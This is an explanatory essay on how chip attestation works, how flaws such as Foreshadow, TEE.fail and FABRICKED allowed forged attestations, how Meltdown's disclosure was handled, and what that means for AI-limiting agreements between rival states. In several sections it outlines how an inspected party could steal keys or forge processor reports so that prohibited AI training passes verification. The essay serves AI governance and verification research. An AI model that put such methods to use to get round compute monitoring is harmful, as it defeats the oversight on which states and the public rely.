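# Disclosing flaws in chip attestation when the states relying on it are rivals

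## What attestation proves, and whom ordinary disclosure trusts

Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity and the software it is running, which a distant party can check. A bank's server can refuse to connect to a machine that cannot show it is running the software it should be, and a company that rents computers in another company's data centre can check what they are running before sending them secret data. Intel and AMD processors can attest, as can NVIDIA's AI chips since the Hopper generation. Several researchers have proposed that rival states could use attestation to check one another's compliance with limits on AI development.

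No agreement between rival states relies on chip attestation, so how one would cope with a flaw has to be inferred from how the chips work and how people have handled flaws in them before. Someone who finds a flaw that lets a cheat forge the chips' statements has to decide whom to tell first. Under coordinated disclosure, the established practice in computer security, the finder reports the flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishes once a fix is ready. Whether this practice suits an agreement between rivals depends on what attestation proves and on who is trusted with early knowledge of the flaw.

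### One attestation, step by step

Call the state or company whose chips produce the attestations, and which physically holds them, the inspected party. The relying party is the state or body that accepts the attestations as evidence of compliance. Suppose that an inspected party has declared a data centre, and that the relying party wants to know the condition of one NVIDIA H100 inside it. NVIDIA publishes little about the chip's internals, but Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced most of the sequence together by intercepting calls inside NVIDIA's driver and attestation tools. With a challenge added at the front, it runs like this:

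1. The relying party sends a challenge, a random number that nobody could have predicted. The signed reply must contain it. As Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues explain in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, a matching number shows that the signature came after the challenge, so a recording of an old reply will not pass.
2. The chip measures its software. A measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a piece of code, and in practice any change to the code changes the fingerprint. The H100's report holds 64 such records, covering firmware and configuration.
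3. The chip signs the report with its attestation key, a secret number that is supposed never to leave the silicon. A matching public key is enough to check the signature but not to produce one.
4. The relying party checks that the key belongs to a genuine chip. It follows a chain of five certificates. The lowest covers the attestation key and carries the signature of a device identity key, which NVIDIA burns into each chip at manufacture. The highest is a root certificate that NVIDIA signs for itself, and the relying party uses its own stored copy of that one, in case someone has tampered with the copy on the machine. It also asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain.
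5. The relying party compares the fingerprints in the report with NVIDIA's list of the correct ones for that version of the driver and firmware. A mismatch means that the chip is not in the expected state.

An H100's report describes only the H100. The program that trains or serves a model starts on an ordinary processor, inside an enclave, which is a protected region meant to keep code and data safe even from the machine's owner. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how a remote party checks both parts, using a signed statement from the Intel processor about the software in the enclave and NVIDIA's report on the GPU. For an agreement about training runs, the processor's statement would probably matter more. Relying on it would also give attackers more to exploit, because a flaw in either company's product could undermine the combined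 check. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen papers on security flaws in Intel's and AMD's enclaves.

Even a sound attestation has limits. A fingerprint identifies a program, but someone must still have read that program and concluded that it cannot do what the agreement forbids. The measurement also usually dates from when the software was loaded. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a device may record a value at start-up and sign it much later, so a recent signature does not show that the measurement is recent.

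### The root of trust, and what one stolen key does

Every step above depends on parts that nobody checks during the sequence. The relying party does not inspect the circuit that takes the measurement, or the factory where NVIDIA burned in the identity key. These unchecked parts belong to the root of trust, meaning the keys, circuits and firmware that must be sound for any attestation to be reliable. Birkholz and colleagues use the term for components that produce no evidence about themselves, so someone else, normally the manufacturer, has to vouch for them. In NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, which covers its networking products, the company both vouches for the devices and supplies the list of correct fingerprints.

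The attestation key is the most exposed part of this process. A valid signature shows only that the signer had the secret key, not that the key was still inside the chip. If the inspected party extracts the key from one H100 and copies it to a laptop, the laptop can answer the relying party's fresh challenge. It combines the challenge with the fingerprints of the approved software, which the inspected party can copy from any honest report, and signs the result. The certificates are genuine because the key is genuine, and NVIDIA's revocation service does not list the chip as revoked because nobody has reported a theft. Every check passes, even though the H100 can be running any software.

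The damage one stolen key can do depends on how the relying party checks devices. Each H100 has its own identity key, so a relying party that keeps a register of individual chips would at least know which chip an attestation was supposed to come from. Birkholz and colleagues warn against authorising a device merely because it comes from the right manufacturer. If a relying party did so, a thief could use one key to vouch for a whole hall of machines. Losing the device identity key would be worse than losing the attestation key, because the identity key signs the attestation key's certificate. A thief who had it could certify new attestation keys at will, and no update could replace it because NVIDIA fuses it into the silicon.

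Manufacturers know this and protect the keys. NVIDIA states that the signing key in its newer Blackwell chips is "never exposed to software, firmware, or the host system". *C8s* (2026), a design for running cloud software inside enclaves, relies on attestation reports that no software on the host machine can forge. Both claims concern software, but someone who owns the chip can also open it, lower its voltage or measure its power consumption while it computes. The threat model that Gu and colleagues set out for NVIDIA's system covers only some physical attacks. They allow for an attacker who controls the operating system, rewrites the GPU's firmware and pulls the card out of its slot. They exclude sophisticated physical attacks, such as removing the chip's packaging to probe the connections inside, on the grounds that these are difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

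That is a reasonable place for a commercial product to stop, but much less so for a treaty, since an inspected party with a data centre full of H100s can sacrifice some of them. Birkholz and colleagues note that physical possession of a device makes several attacks possible, so a verifier may trust a device on its own premises but not one held by someone else. Under an agreement between rivals, the other side would hold every relevant chip.

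### What states might use attestation for

The proposals start from the fact that computation is hard to observe from outside. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they cannot show whether its chips are answering customers' questions or training a new model, and most chips that answer questions can also be used for training.

MIRI's *Summary* of a November 2024 paper by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart describes what states would want to check if they agreed to halt or limit AI development. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that building very powerful AI under present conditions would probably kill everyone.) Chips could confirm their own location to a distant authority. They could log their activity, or a second, simpler computer attached to each chip could do the logging, so that inspectors could later look for a prohibited training run. States could also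 test each other's models inside enclaves and check that the model being tested is the one its owner trained or deployed. All of these uses need a signature the relying party can trust, but MIRI says a well-resourced attacker could currently extract a chip's private key and use it to fake the chip's location.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, sorts possible agreements by how well states could verify them. It classes rules about what data centres compute as not verifiable today but verifiable after about five years of serious effort. One scheme it describes needs purpose-built verification hardware in the data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have inspected and trust. *AI Verification* (Harack 2026) explains how the two would work together. Hardware at the inspected party's site produces a cryptographic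 commitment to each computation, a kind of fingerprint that identifies the data without revealing it. The inspected party later brings the data to the trusted data centre, where the commitment shows whether it is the true data and agreed tests run on it without either side seeing the other's secrets. The first stage would need attestation, or something that does the same job, because a commitment is worthless if the hardware falsified it.

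Harack thinks that today's commercial technology is "probably enough to get us started", and he can point to a demonstration in which OpenMined (a non-profit), the UK's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic inspected code together and ran it over private data from more than one of them. All three, however, wanted the exercise to work. Harack is far more cautious about state secrets, because the designers of these chips did not set out to resist a great power. He suggests that it might be foolhardy to bet against the United States or China if either tried hard to break them. The proposals differ in how much they would rely on attestation alone, but a party that did rely on it should expect flaws.

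### How ordinary disclosure works

Gu and colleagues found some weaknesses in NVIDIA's system, mostly unencrypted control data that a hostile host could read or alter. They reported the weaknesses to NVIDIA's product security team, as nearly any researcher in the field would have done.

Art Manion, then a manager at the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated such reports for some thirty years, described the usual practice to the US Senate after the disclosure of the processor flaw Meltdown. Manion (2018), in *Written Testimony of Art Manion*, gives it five phases:

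- **Discovery:** someone finds the flaw.
- **Reporting:** the finder tells the manufacturer, or a coordinator such as CERT/CC.
- **Validation:** whoever received the report confirms that the flaw is real and judges how serious it is.
- **Remediation:** the manufacturer develops and tests a fix, and the parties plan the announcement.
- **Publication:** the public learns of the flaw and, ideally, gets the fix at the same moment.

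CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* adds a separate deployment phase, in which the people who run the affected machines install the fix. From the first report to publication, everyone who knows about the flaw is normally under an embargo, an agreed period of secrecy.

The order in which parties are told about a flaw depends on what they can do about it. Manion puts the original manufacturers first, because they can repair the flaw at its source. Companies whose products contain or depend on the faulty part come next. For a processor flaw, these are chiefly operating system makers, who often have to write half of the fix. A third group is told before the public only in rare and serious cases. It includes large cloud companies and other operators whose updates protect many users at once, and the bodies that look after critical infrastructure.

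The order follows a principle that CERT/CC calls reducing harm, which means helping defenders to act without giving attackers an advantage. Each extra person told can leak, and Manion accepts that risk in order to include more of them. He also mentions that coordinators sometimes leave a manufacturer out of the early notice because they do not trust it to cooperate and worry that it will publish too soon. He does not consider a recipient who would keep the flaw secret and exploit it.

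### The operator changes sides

In CERT/CC's scheme, the operator of an affected machine is a "deployer", who reads the advisory, decides which fixes are urgent and installs them. The attacker is assumed to be someone other than the operator. Early notice lets operators protect their machines sooner, and it is limited only because the information might leak.

Under an AI agreement, the operator is the party being inspected. If it is honest, nothing changes. But if it wants to carry out a prohibited training run, early notice of a flaw that lets it forge attestations would go to the one party with both a motive to exploit the flaw and physical access to the chips. This argument is an inference from comparing the disclosure rules with the verification proposals, and no source on disclosure makes it about treaties.

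Commercial computing offers a rough precedent for giving an untrusted party advance notice of a flaw. Gu and colleagues describe a threat model in which the host machine and its administrators count as untrusted, and the enclave exists to protect customers from them. Yet the large cloud companies that employ those administrators are among the operators whom Manion would tell before the public. This seems tolerable because a cloud company caught robbing its customers would lose them, and has little to gain from any single one. A state that believed its security depended on winning an AI race would weigh the risks and gains differently.

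The usual repair also works less well against an operator of this kind. Suppose a flaw lets someone with physical access to a chip read out its device identity key, and NVIDIA writes new firmware to close it. A week's advance notice, which ordinarily lets an operator prepare the update, could also give an inspected party time to extract keys before installing the update on schedule. The extracted keys would still produce valid signatures until NVIDIA learned which chips they came from and revoked those chips' certificates.

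The agreement also cannot keep the flaw secret from operators, because they hold the machines and have to install the fix or let somebody in to install it. Many of them would be serving commercial customers on the same models of chip, and those customers need the repair too. Telling the relying party first does not solve the problem either, at least where the limits bind both sides. Harack and colleagues observe that under some agreements, each state would prove its own compliance while checking the other's. Each government would then be the relying party for its rival's chips and the inspected party for its own, so a warning to either one would reach an operator.

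## Who was told about Meltdown and Foreshadow, and when

In June 2017 Intel, AMD and Arm learned that many processors built to their designs had flaws that let a program read memory it was not allowed to access. They and the companies they told kept the flaws secret for seven months. At least two Chinese companies knew before the public did, but the US agencies that normally respond to such flaws did not. On 3 January 2018, the day those flaws became public, Intel received the first report of another flaw, Foreshadow, which let an attacker forge attestations.

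Meltdown and Foreshadow are close precedents, even though neither involved a treaty. Rival states were using the same faulty processors, and somebody had to choose whom to warn first. The Meltdown disclosure is also well documented, because both houses of Congress wrote to the companies and asked who had known what.

### Seven months of secrecy

Meltdown and Spectre, the 2017 flaws, both exploit speculative execution, in which a processor that would otherwise sit idle predicts what a program will do next and computes ahead. If the prediction is wrong, or the program wasn't allowed to read the data, the processor discards the results. By then the data has left a trace in the cache, a small, fast memory, and an attacker can recover it by timing later reads. Meltdown lets an ordinary program read the memory of the kernel, the most privileged part of the operating system. Spectre makes other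 programs leak their own data. Manion told the Senate that users of shared cloud machines were particularly at risk, since a stranger's code may be running on the same machine.

The disclosure went like this:

- **1 June 2017:** Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws, reported the problem to Intel, AMD and Arm. The date comes from Horn (2018), the team member who found it.
- **By 11 June:** Arm told its "architecture partners". Arm licenses designs and sells no chips of its own. These partners design their own processors to be compatible with Arm's, so only they could check whether theirs had the flaws. Arm's other licensees, which manufacture its finished designs, heard in January, according to Kim (2018), in *Testimony of Joyce Kim*. Kim was Arm's chief marketing officer.
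- **30 August:** Project Zero's usual deadline, 90 days after the report, passed without publication. Intel (2018), in a letter to a committee of the House of Representatives, said that Google eventually moved it to 9 January 2018 after consulting the companies working on fixes.
- **Date unknown:** Once the fixes were far enough along, Intel told certain computer manufacturers and cloud companies, which agreed to keep the information confidential until 9 January. Intel's letter does not say when it did this.
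- **November:** Public traces of the flaws began to appear, by Manion's account.
- **3 January 2018:** The flaws became public, 216 days after the first report and six days ahead of schedule. US-CERT, the federal government's computer emergency team, and CERT/CC both learned of them from the publication.

The secret seems to have come out through the repair work. People who propose changes to Linux usually explain them. According to Taipei Times (2018), Michael Schwarz and his colleagues at Graz University of Technology noticed developers pushing hard for certain changes without explaining them, and concluded that technology companies were secretly racing to block a serious attack. The Graz researchers reported Meltdown to Intel themselves. They then heard that they were the fourth to report this class of attack within months, according to a Wired article quoted in Gruber (2018).

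Other people drew similar conclusions from the patches, which SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers* gives as the reason for the early publication. Intel called the publication a leak in its letter, but by SecurityWeek's account it could have happened without anyone breaking a promise.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, told Congress that it had left the chipmakers to decide whether to warn governments, Global News reported. The House committee questioned seven companies, including all three chipmakers, and none had told US-CERT or CERT/CC before publication. IBM, which was not among the seven, reported contacting the US government before 3 January. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Slam Private Sector for Meltdown and Spectre Secrecy* (2018) quotes the Senate committee's chairman as saying that IBM was the only company to do so, but does not name the agency or give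 a date.

### Which Chinese companies knew

Robert McMillan and Liza Lin reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in late January 2018 that Intel had told Chinese companies about the flaws before it told the US government. Fox Business also ran the article, as *Intel warned Chinese companies of chip flaw before U.S. Government*. The reporters named Lenovo and Alibaba, and a Senate committee later added Huawei. The evidence is much better for some of these companies than for others.

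Lenovo acknowledged that it knew early. A spokeswoman said that Lenovo could advise its customers on 3 January because of "the work we'd done ahead of that date" with processor and operating system makers. Lenovo also said that a non-disclosure agreement protected what Intel had told it.

The *Journal*'s account of Alibaba, China's largest seller of cloud computing, relied on one unnamed person familiar with the company. Alibaba's cloud unit would not say when it had learned of the flaws, but called the idea that it might have shared information with the Chinese authorities "speculative and baseless". That denial leaves open whether Alibaba knew about the flaws before they were made public.

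The evidence on Huawei comes from the Senate. In February 2018 John Thune and Bill Nelson, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wrote to twelve organisations about the flaws. Their letters (Senate Commerce Committee, 2018) mention "a handful of Chinese customers" who learned early, but cite the *Journal*'s article for this, so they don't independently confirm it. The senators also asked each recipient to name every outside body it had told before publication, including foreign government agencies. At a hearing on 11 July, Thune said the committee had confirmed that Huawei knew in advance, according to CyberScoop's *Senators question vulnerability disclosure process after Spectre and Meltdown stumbles*. He was presumably relying on the replies, which would make his statement better evidence than an anonymous source.

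Who told Huawei remains unclear. Defense One's *China Likely Knew about Spectre and Meltdown Bugs Before the US* attributes the notice only to "chipmakers" in general. Intel would not identify the companies it had briefed, and Kim did not name any of Arm's partners in testimony. Knowing the source would help date the notice. If Huawei was one of Arm's architecture partners, it could have known by 11 June, almost seven months before US-CERT. If it heard from Intel as a customer, or from Arm as an ordinary licensee, it may have learned much later, perhaps only days before the public.

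The evidence that the Chinese government knew is thin. Jake Williams, a former US National Security Agency (NSA) employee who ran a security company, told the *Journal* it was a "near certainty" because the Chinese authorities routinely monitor such communications. He was reasoning from general practice and offered no evidence about this case. Defense One reported that witnesses at the Senate hearing thought the Chinese companies had likely passed the information on, but the only witness it quotes on the point, Manion, made the weaker claim that nobody can really control what foreign companies tell their governments. China's rule requiring companies to report flaws to the state came later, in 2021.

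What a country's companies know does not always reach its government. Microsoft and Amazon had early notice, yet Rob Joyce, then the White House's top cybersecurity official, said the NSA "did not know about these flaws". Staff at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) also said they had learned of the flaws from the news. An intelligence agency might have reasons to deny knowing about a flaw even if it did know, but DHS had no obvious reason to pretend.

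The researchers who spoke to the *Journal* knew of no misuse of the information by anyone in China. This is weak reassurance, since Kim testified that Arm cannot detect whether someone has exploited the flaws. The record indicates that some Chinese companies had the information early enough for their government to have benefited, but nobody has shown that it did.

### Intel's defence and its critics

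Intel said in its letter that, before the news broke, it told only companies that could help test the fixes and deliver them to users. It needed manufacturers and cloud companies for this because it mostly sells components rather than finished computers. It argued that telling more of the industry would probably not have produced fixes any faster and would have made a leak more likely.

The House committee asked whether the secrecy might have harmed hospitals and energy companies. Intel replied that most industrial control systems were at low risk because they do not run unfamiliar code, and that warning their operators early would not have sped up the repair.

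Intel's test for early notice did not consider nationality. Under it, Lenovo qualified because it makes computers, and DHS failed because it doesn't write patches. Dave Aitel, chief executive of the security company Immunity, also thought warning a few large global companies made sense.

Intel's defence is less convincing on governments. The company said it had planned to brief them before 9 January, but the flaws became public before it could. By 3 January, however, it had known about the flaws for about seven months and had briefed no government. If publication had gone to schedule, governments would have received at most six days' notice. Microsoft runs a programme that warns selected governments five days before a flaw becomes public, but Manion pointed out that this news came out six days early, a day before that warning would have been due.

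Senator Nelson called the failure to notify the government "baffling and also inexcusable", and Senator Thune told reporters it was "a big mistake". Intel declined the committee's invitation to testify, so Kim was the only witness from industry. She said that Arm had not told officials because the complexity of the flaws made them "a very, very unprecedented event", according to Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018). That complexity helps explain why the fixes took so long, but not why Arm didn't tell officials, especially as it had told its architecture partners within ten days.

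Manion's criticism was milder. He thought the process was "reasonably successful" because competitors had cooperated and the largest software and cloud companies had protected many users at once. But he thought the companies had worried too much about premature disclosure. They could have included more manufacturers and informed the US government, and possibly other governments, sooner. In his experience, a secret this big was unlikely to last anyway. He knew of no leak by US-CERT or the two other DHS teams he named, and of only a few by organisations that CERT/CC had notified privately, across thirty years and tens of thousands of cases.

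Manion was not neutral, since CERT/CC works closely with DHS and the companies had left it out too. But the way the secret got out supports his view. If outsiders worked it out from patches, which companies had to write whether or not any government knew, then not telling officials did little to protect the secret.

The surprise also caused problems. DHS's emergency team first directed people to an advisory saying that only a new processor could fully remove the flaws. This was close to the truth, because Manion also expected that most of them would need new hardware, but it was little help to someone deciding what to do that week. The team later told users to install the patches. The cloud company Joyent had received no early notice, and its chief technology officer complained that others had a six-month head start. DigitalOcean, another smaller cloud company, was still testing a fix on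 19 January.

Some of the patches caused new problems. Intel's patches made machines unstable, and an early Meltdown fix for Windows 7 let any user take complete control of the computer. Manion attributed such failures to the complexity of the flaws and, in some cases, to short lead time.

Manufacturers also told Manion that fairness was a reason for not notifying governments in advance. Governments both buy chips and regulate the companies that sell them, so a company that warns one government has to decide whether to warn the others. The senators wanted the US government to be told earlier, but Chinese officials could have asked for the same on the same grounds. Neither government would have had a stronger claim under Intel's test of who could help with the repair.

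### How Foreshadow forged attestations

Meltdown exposed secrets in a computer's memory but did not itself let anyone forge an attestation. Foreshadow made forgery possible by attacking Software Guard Extensions (SGX), the feature with which many Intel processors create enclaves. Intel supplies one of these enclaves, the Quoting Enclave, which holds the processor's attestation key and signs the statements that vouch for all the others. In *Foreshadow*, Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues (2018) extracted that key using software alone.

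The underlying mechanism is similar to Meltdown's. Based on the description in CERT/CC's *Intel processors are vulnerable to a speculative execution side-channel attack* (2018), it works roughly like this:

1. The attacker's program tries to read an address inside the enclave that currently has no valid link to physical memory. The processor has to refuse, and it raises a fault.
2. Before the fault takes effect, the processor computes ahead. If the enclave's data happens to be in the level 1 cache, the processor uses it as though the read were legitimate.
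3. The attacker has arranged for the next instruction to use the secret byte as an index, so its value determines which location in the attacker's own memory the processor fetches.
4. The processor cancels everything, but the fetched location stays in the cache. The attacker times a read of each possible location, and the fast one reveals the byte.

An attacker who repeats this can read an enclave's entire contents. Foreshadow works even if the enclave is not running and its code has no bugs, so careful programming offers no protection against it. Other researchers had used Spectre against enclaves at about the same time, but their attacks depended on vulnerable code inside the enclave, which its developers could in principle remove.

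Van Bulck and colleagues signed false statements with the attestation key and sent them to a remote party, where they passed the checks. As far as the remote party could tell, a genuine enclave was running approved code. In fact, the code was running outside any enclave, under the researchers' full control. An inspected party could mount the same attack with a key stolen from an H100. The researchers' attack needed only software, so even a manufacturer that leaves sophisticated physical attacks out of its threat model would have had to worry about it.

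Intel had designed SGX so that nobody could link an attestation to the processor that signed it, and this privacy feature made the damage worse. A forged attestation looked the same whichever machine the key came from, and Van Bulck and colleagues warned that a single compromised machine was enough to erode trust in all of them. An agreement between states would presumably require identifiable chips, but an inspected party could still run the attack on each vulnerable processor it owned.

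An attack would probably leave no trace, because typical system logs do not record it and someone who controls the machine can alter the logs anyway. Since a patch does not protect keys that have already been stolen, CERT/CC advised users to consider replacing their keys as well as updating their processors. If a treaty had relied on SGX in 2018, the relying party would have needed other evidence to tell honest attestations made before the repair from forged ones.

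### Who knew about Foreshadow early

Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium reported Foreshadow to Intel on 3 January 2018. A second team, from the Technion in Israel, the University of Michigan and two Australian institutions, found it independently and reported it on 23 January. While investigating, Intel's researchers discovered two related flaws that exposed operating systems and the virtual machines of other cloud customers. The public learned of all three on 14 August, 223 days after the first report.

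The second discovery was independent of the first, but probably not of Meltdown. Two members of the second team, Daniel Genkin and Yuval Yarom, also co-wrote the Meltdown and Spectre papers. They already knew how speculative execution could leak data, so asking whether enclaves leaked in the same way was a natural next step. The Leuven researchers, by contrast, say they worked independently of Meltdown and Spectre.

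The reports that Lenovo, Alibaba and Huawei had early notice concern Meltdown and Spectre. The *Journal*'s article appeared more than six months before Foreshadow became public, and Thune spoke about Huawei a month before. The companies therefore had early notice of a technique closely related to Foreshadow, but the reports don't establish that they had early notice of a way to forge attestations. A capable team that learned of Meltdown in mid-2017 could have started looking for something like Foreshadow months before Meltdown became public, though no evidence suggests that a Chinese team did.

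CERT/CC's note on Foreshadow is not good evidence that CERT/CC, a body close to the US government, knew about the flaw early. The note lists Intel as "notified" on 14 April 2018, four months before publication. Intel must have heard earlier than that, since the Leuven researchers had reported the flaw to it in January. The date might mean that CERT/CC was in touch with Intel by April. But the note also gives 14 April as the day the flaw became public, which is wrong. Most likely, someone entered April instead of August in both places.

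Some companies certainly knew early. In a statement in CERT/CC's note, Intel says it worked with other technology companies and with makers of operating systems and virtual machine software, but it does not name them. Neither the note nor the discoverers' website mentions early notice to any government or any Chinese company. Neither was written to list the recipients, however, so some in either group may have known.

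At the Senate hearing on 11 July, Nelson asked "What about the next one?", meaning the flaw that might follow Meltdown and Spectre. Foreshadow was still under embargo. Intel had known about it for 189 days, and the public learned of it 34 days later.

### What the companies changed

By the time of the hearing, some companies had begun to warn the US government earlier. When Variant 4, another flaw in the Spectre family, emerged in 2018, Arm flew its chief architect from Cambridge to Washington to brief DHS before publication. It also gave the affected manufacturers of its designs about a month's notice, whereas they had not heard about the original flaws until January. Kim says in her written testimony that Arm had not warned Washington about the original flaws, although MeriTalk's report reads as though it had. Thune said that several companies had told the government about the newer variants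 more than a month in advance.

Arm also adopted a written policy for handling flaws, based on international standards, and set up a website where researchers could report them. Intel was vaguer; in January it had pointed to a public pledge of transparency and said it was still working out what lessons to draw.

The changes were voluntary. Senator Maggie Hassan wanted the government to consider requiring its equipment suppliers to notify DHS promptly. Thune hoped that industry would solve the problem without a mandate from Congress, and Manion also preferred that companies act out of habit rather than because of regulation. Thune and his House counterpart later wrote to CERT/CC about improving the process. *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2018) quotes their letter, in which they stressed timely notice to companies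 that have to test patches thoroughly before installing them.

From the senators' point of view, Arm's briefing on Variant 4 corrected the mistake of 2017. But under an agreement in which the United States and China relied on the same chips to check each other, a similar briefing about a flaw like Foreshadow would give one party a head start over the other, and a private company in Britain would have decided to give it.

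## Working out what a flaw breaks and what a head start is worth

A head start is the time during which one party to an agreement knows of a flaw and the other does not. Its value depends mostly on the flaw, so whoever finds one should try to answer four questions before telling anybody else:

1. Does the flaw allow forged attestations, expose protected data, or both? Forgery helps the inspected party, which could pass off prohibited work as permitted work. Exposure helps whoever wants the other side's secrets.
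2. Does the attack need physical access to the chip? An inspected state always has it, so it could use the flaw either way. The answer matters because it determines who else could.
3. Does breaking one chip discredit only that chip, or every chip of the same model?
4. Can the manufacturer repair the flaw without replacing hardware? If not, an embargo has no fix to wait for.

A university team can usually answer the questions about forgery and physical access by experiment, but often only the manufacturer knows the details needed to tell whether a repair is possible. Attacks published in 2025 and 2026 provide examples.

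### The attacks of 2025

In autumn 2025, two groups of university researchers published three attacks on server processor enclaves. All three require a device placed between the processor and its memory, so the attacker must be able to open the machine.

Researchers from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built Battering RAM, a device that KU Leuven says cost less than 50 euros. According to Intel, it let them read and write memory that SGX was supposed to protect. A group from Georgia Tech and Purdue built WireTap, which only reads memory and cost about $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025).

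An attack that only reads data can also allow forgery, because enclaves hold attestation keys. Intel confirms that both methods can reach these keys. Foreshadow also both exposed data and allowed forgery, as did *SGAxe*, a later software attack in which researchers retrieved a key belonging to Intel's Quoting Enclave. Anyone assessing a new flaw that exposes enclave memory should probably assume that it also allows forgery until someone shows otherwise.

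WireTap and Battering RAM affected an older generation of Intel servers. By the end of October the Georgia Tech and Purdue group had extended its work to newer ones, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists three later generations of its Xeon processors as affected. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report that they extracted the key a processor uses to certify its attestation keys from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully trusted and up to date. They could then certify attestation keys of their own and sign any statement they liked, as a thief with an H100's device identity key could. The forgeries worked for SGX and for Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), the Intel feature that protects a whole virtual machine rather than one program.

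Chuang and colleagues' result on AMD's processors was narrower. On a current AMD server, they extracted a signing key from software running inside a virtual machine protected by SEV-SNP, AMD's counterpart to TDX. The key belonged to that software, not to AMD's attestation system, and they do not report forging AMD attestations. Their research showed both forged attestations and exposed secrets on Intel, but only exposed secrets on AMD.

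### Passing NVIDIA's check with a report from another computer

Chuang and colleagues also defeated NVIDIA's GPU attestation without extracting a key from any NVIDIA chip. They forged the Intel half of the combined check and presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. Their GPU workloads then passed the check while running without enclave protection. They demonstrated this on two applications, a tool for hosting programming notebooks and an interface to a language model. Both used dstack, a toolkit from the blockchain company Phala Network.

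In NVIDIA's design, the GPU releases the keys for its protected session only after the chain of attestations passes verification, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. This safeguard is only as reliable as the processor's part of the chain, where a forged statement can pass.

An inspected party might not need to borrow a report from elsewhere. Suppose the relying party keeps a register of every GPU and challenges each one. Each GPU could accurately report that it is running approved firmware in its protected mode. But none of those reports would describe the program that the processor is sending to the GPU, and the inspected party could forge a statement from the processor that the program is approved. This is an inference from how the processor and GPU reports fit together, and the researchers did not test it. If it is right, someone who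 found a flaw in a processor might not realise that the GPU check fails too.

The finder of a flaw needs to know what the attestation covered before saying what the flaw breaks, because some parts of these systems produce no attestation. On NVIDIA's B300 servers, for example, several customers can share the switches that connect the GPUs. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that a customer can verify the processor's evidence and the GPU's protected mode, but cannot yet verify the software that manages the switches or the routing tables it sets. A cheat who altered that software would not have to forge any attestation.

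### One chip or the whole product line

Under Intel's current system, each server has its own attestation key, so a thief who steals one key can impersonate only that server. But Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, points out that a relying party cannot tell whether a signature came from a compromised key. Once people know that one machine has been broken, they have reason to doubt signatures from every machine of that type.

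A register of individual chips would not remove this doubt, but it could slow a cheat down. Suppose 100,000 GPUs sit in servers of eight, which makes 12,500 servers. The inspected party needs to break only one server if the relying party accepts any genuine Intel key, but all 12,500 if it expects a particular key from each. If each team broke one server a day, which is purely a guess, a hundred teams would need 125 days. A three-month head start would end before they finished, although they could use each server as soon as they had broken it.

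One broken chip can also compromise a whole system when every enclave in it holds the same key. Secret Network, a blockchain worth about $57 million when Chuang and colleagues examined it, keeps its users' transactions private with a single master key, which every participating machine holds in an enclave. The researchers obtained the key by attacking one machine, without forging an attestation. Two states that kept a shared decryption key in enclaves on both sides would have the same weakness.

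Operators of such networks have since started to check where machines are. Some require proof that a processor is in a secure cloud data centre, and some accept only listed processors in places they consider safe. Intel similarly suggests that owners identify the machines they control so that others can judge how well those machines are guarded. This helps a customer who trusts a large cloud company more than an anonymous operator. It does little for a relying party whose rival owns the building, because knowing where a chip is doesn't show whether anyone has opened the server.

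### Which flaws the manufacturers repaired

The manufacturers had no plans to fix the flaws behind the three attacks of 2025. Intel said it had never promised that its memory encryption would stop attackers with this kind of physical access. It declined to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known flaws, for WireTap or Battering RAM, and kept the same position after TEE.fail. AMD took the same view of TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, which appears to be its response to Battering RAM, AMD also ruled out a fix.

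A fix may not have been possible anyway. SecurityWeek reported that the Battering RAM researchers confirmed that no software or firmware update would help. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not update the memory encryption in processors already sold, and they expect attacks of this kind to work for the foreseeable future. Intel did recommend a setting on its newer processors that gives extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM, which redirect memory, but it did not claim that the setting gives extra protection against attacks that only read memory.

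A manufacturer can call a flaw out of scope and still fix it. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes an attack that needs physical access and falls outside AMD's threat model, yet AMD released updates as an additional defence. "Out of scope" means that the manufacturer didn't promise its customers protection against the attack. States can infer little from the label about how serious the flaw would be for an agreement, or whether the manufacturer would fix it if two governments asked.

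At least one attack published in 2026 works without anyone opening the machine. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) attacked AMD's servers using software alone. Their attacker controls the motherboard's firmware and the software that manages the virtual machines, as any operator would. They could read and write protected memory, and they forged attestation reports.

AMD could repair this one. The researchers reported it in August 2025, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) dates the fixes for its main server processors between 26 November and 15 December. AMD also set a new minimum firmware version for attestations, so a relying party can reject machines without the fix. AMD published the bulletin on 14 April 2026, 120 days after the last of those fixes. During that time, anyone could have looked for the flaw by comparing the old and new firmware.

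AMD and the researchers disagree about what the flaw breaks. Schlüter and colleagues say that it violates both the confidentiality and the integrity of protected machines. AMD rated its severity 5.9 out of 10, with a serious effect on integrity and none on confidentiality. The difference may not matter much to a commercial customer who is about to install the fix anyway, but in an agreement between rival states it affects who gains from a head start. The parties would be unwise to rely on AMD's rating without testing it.

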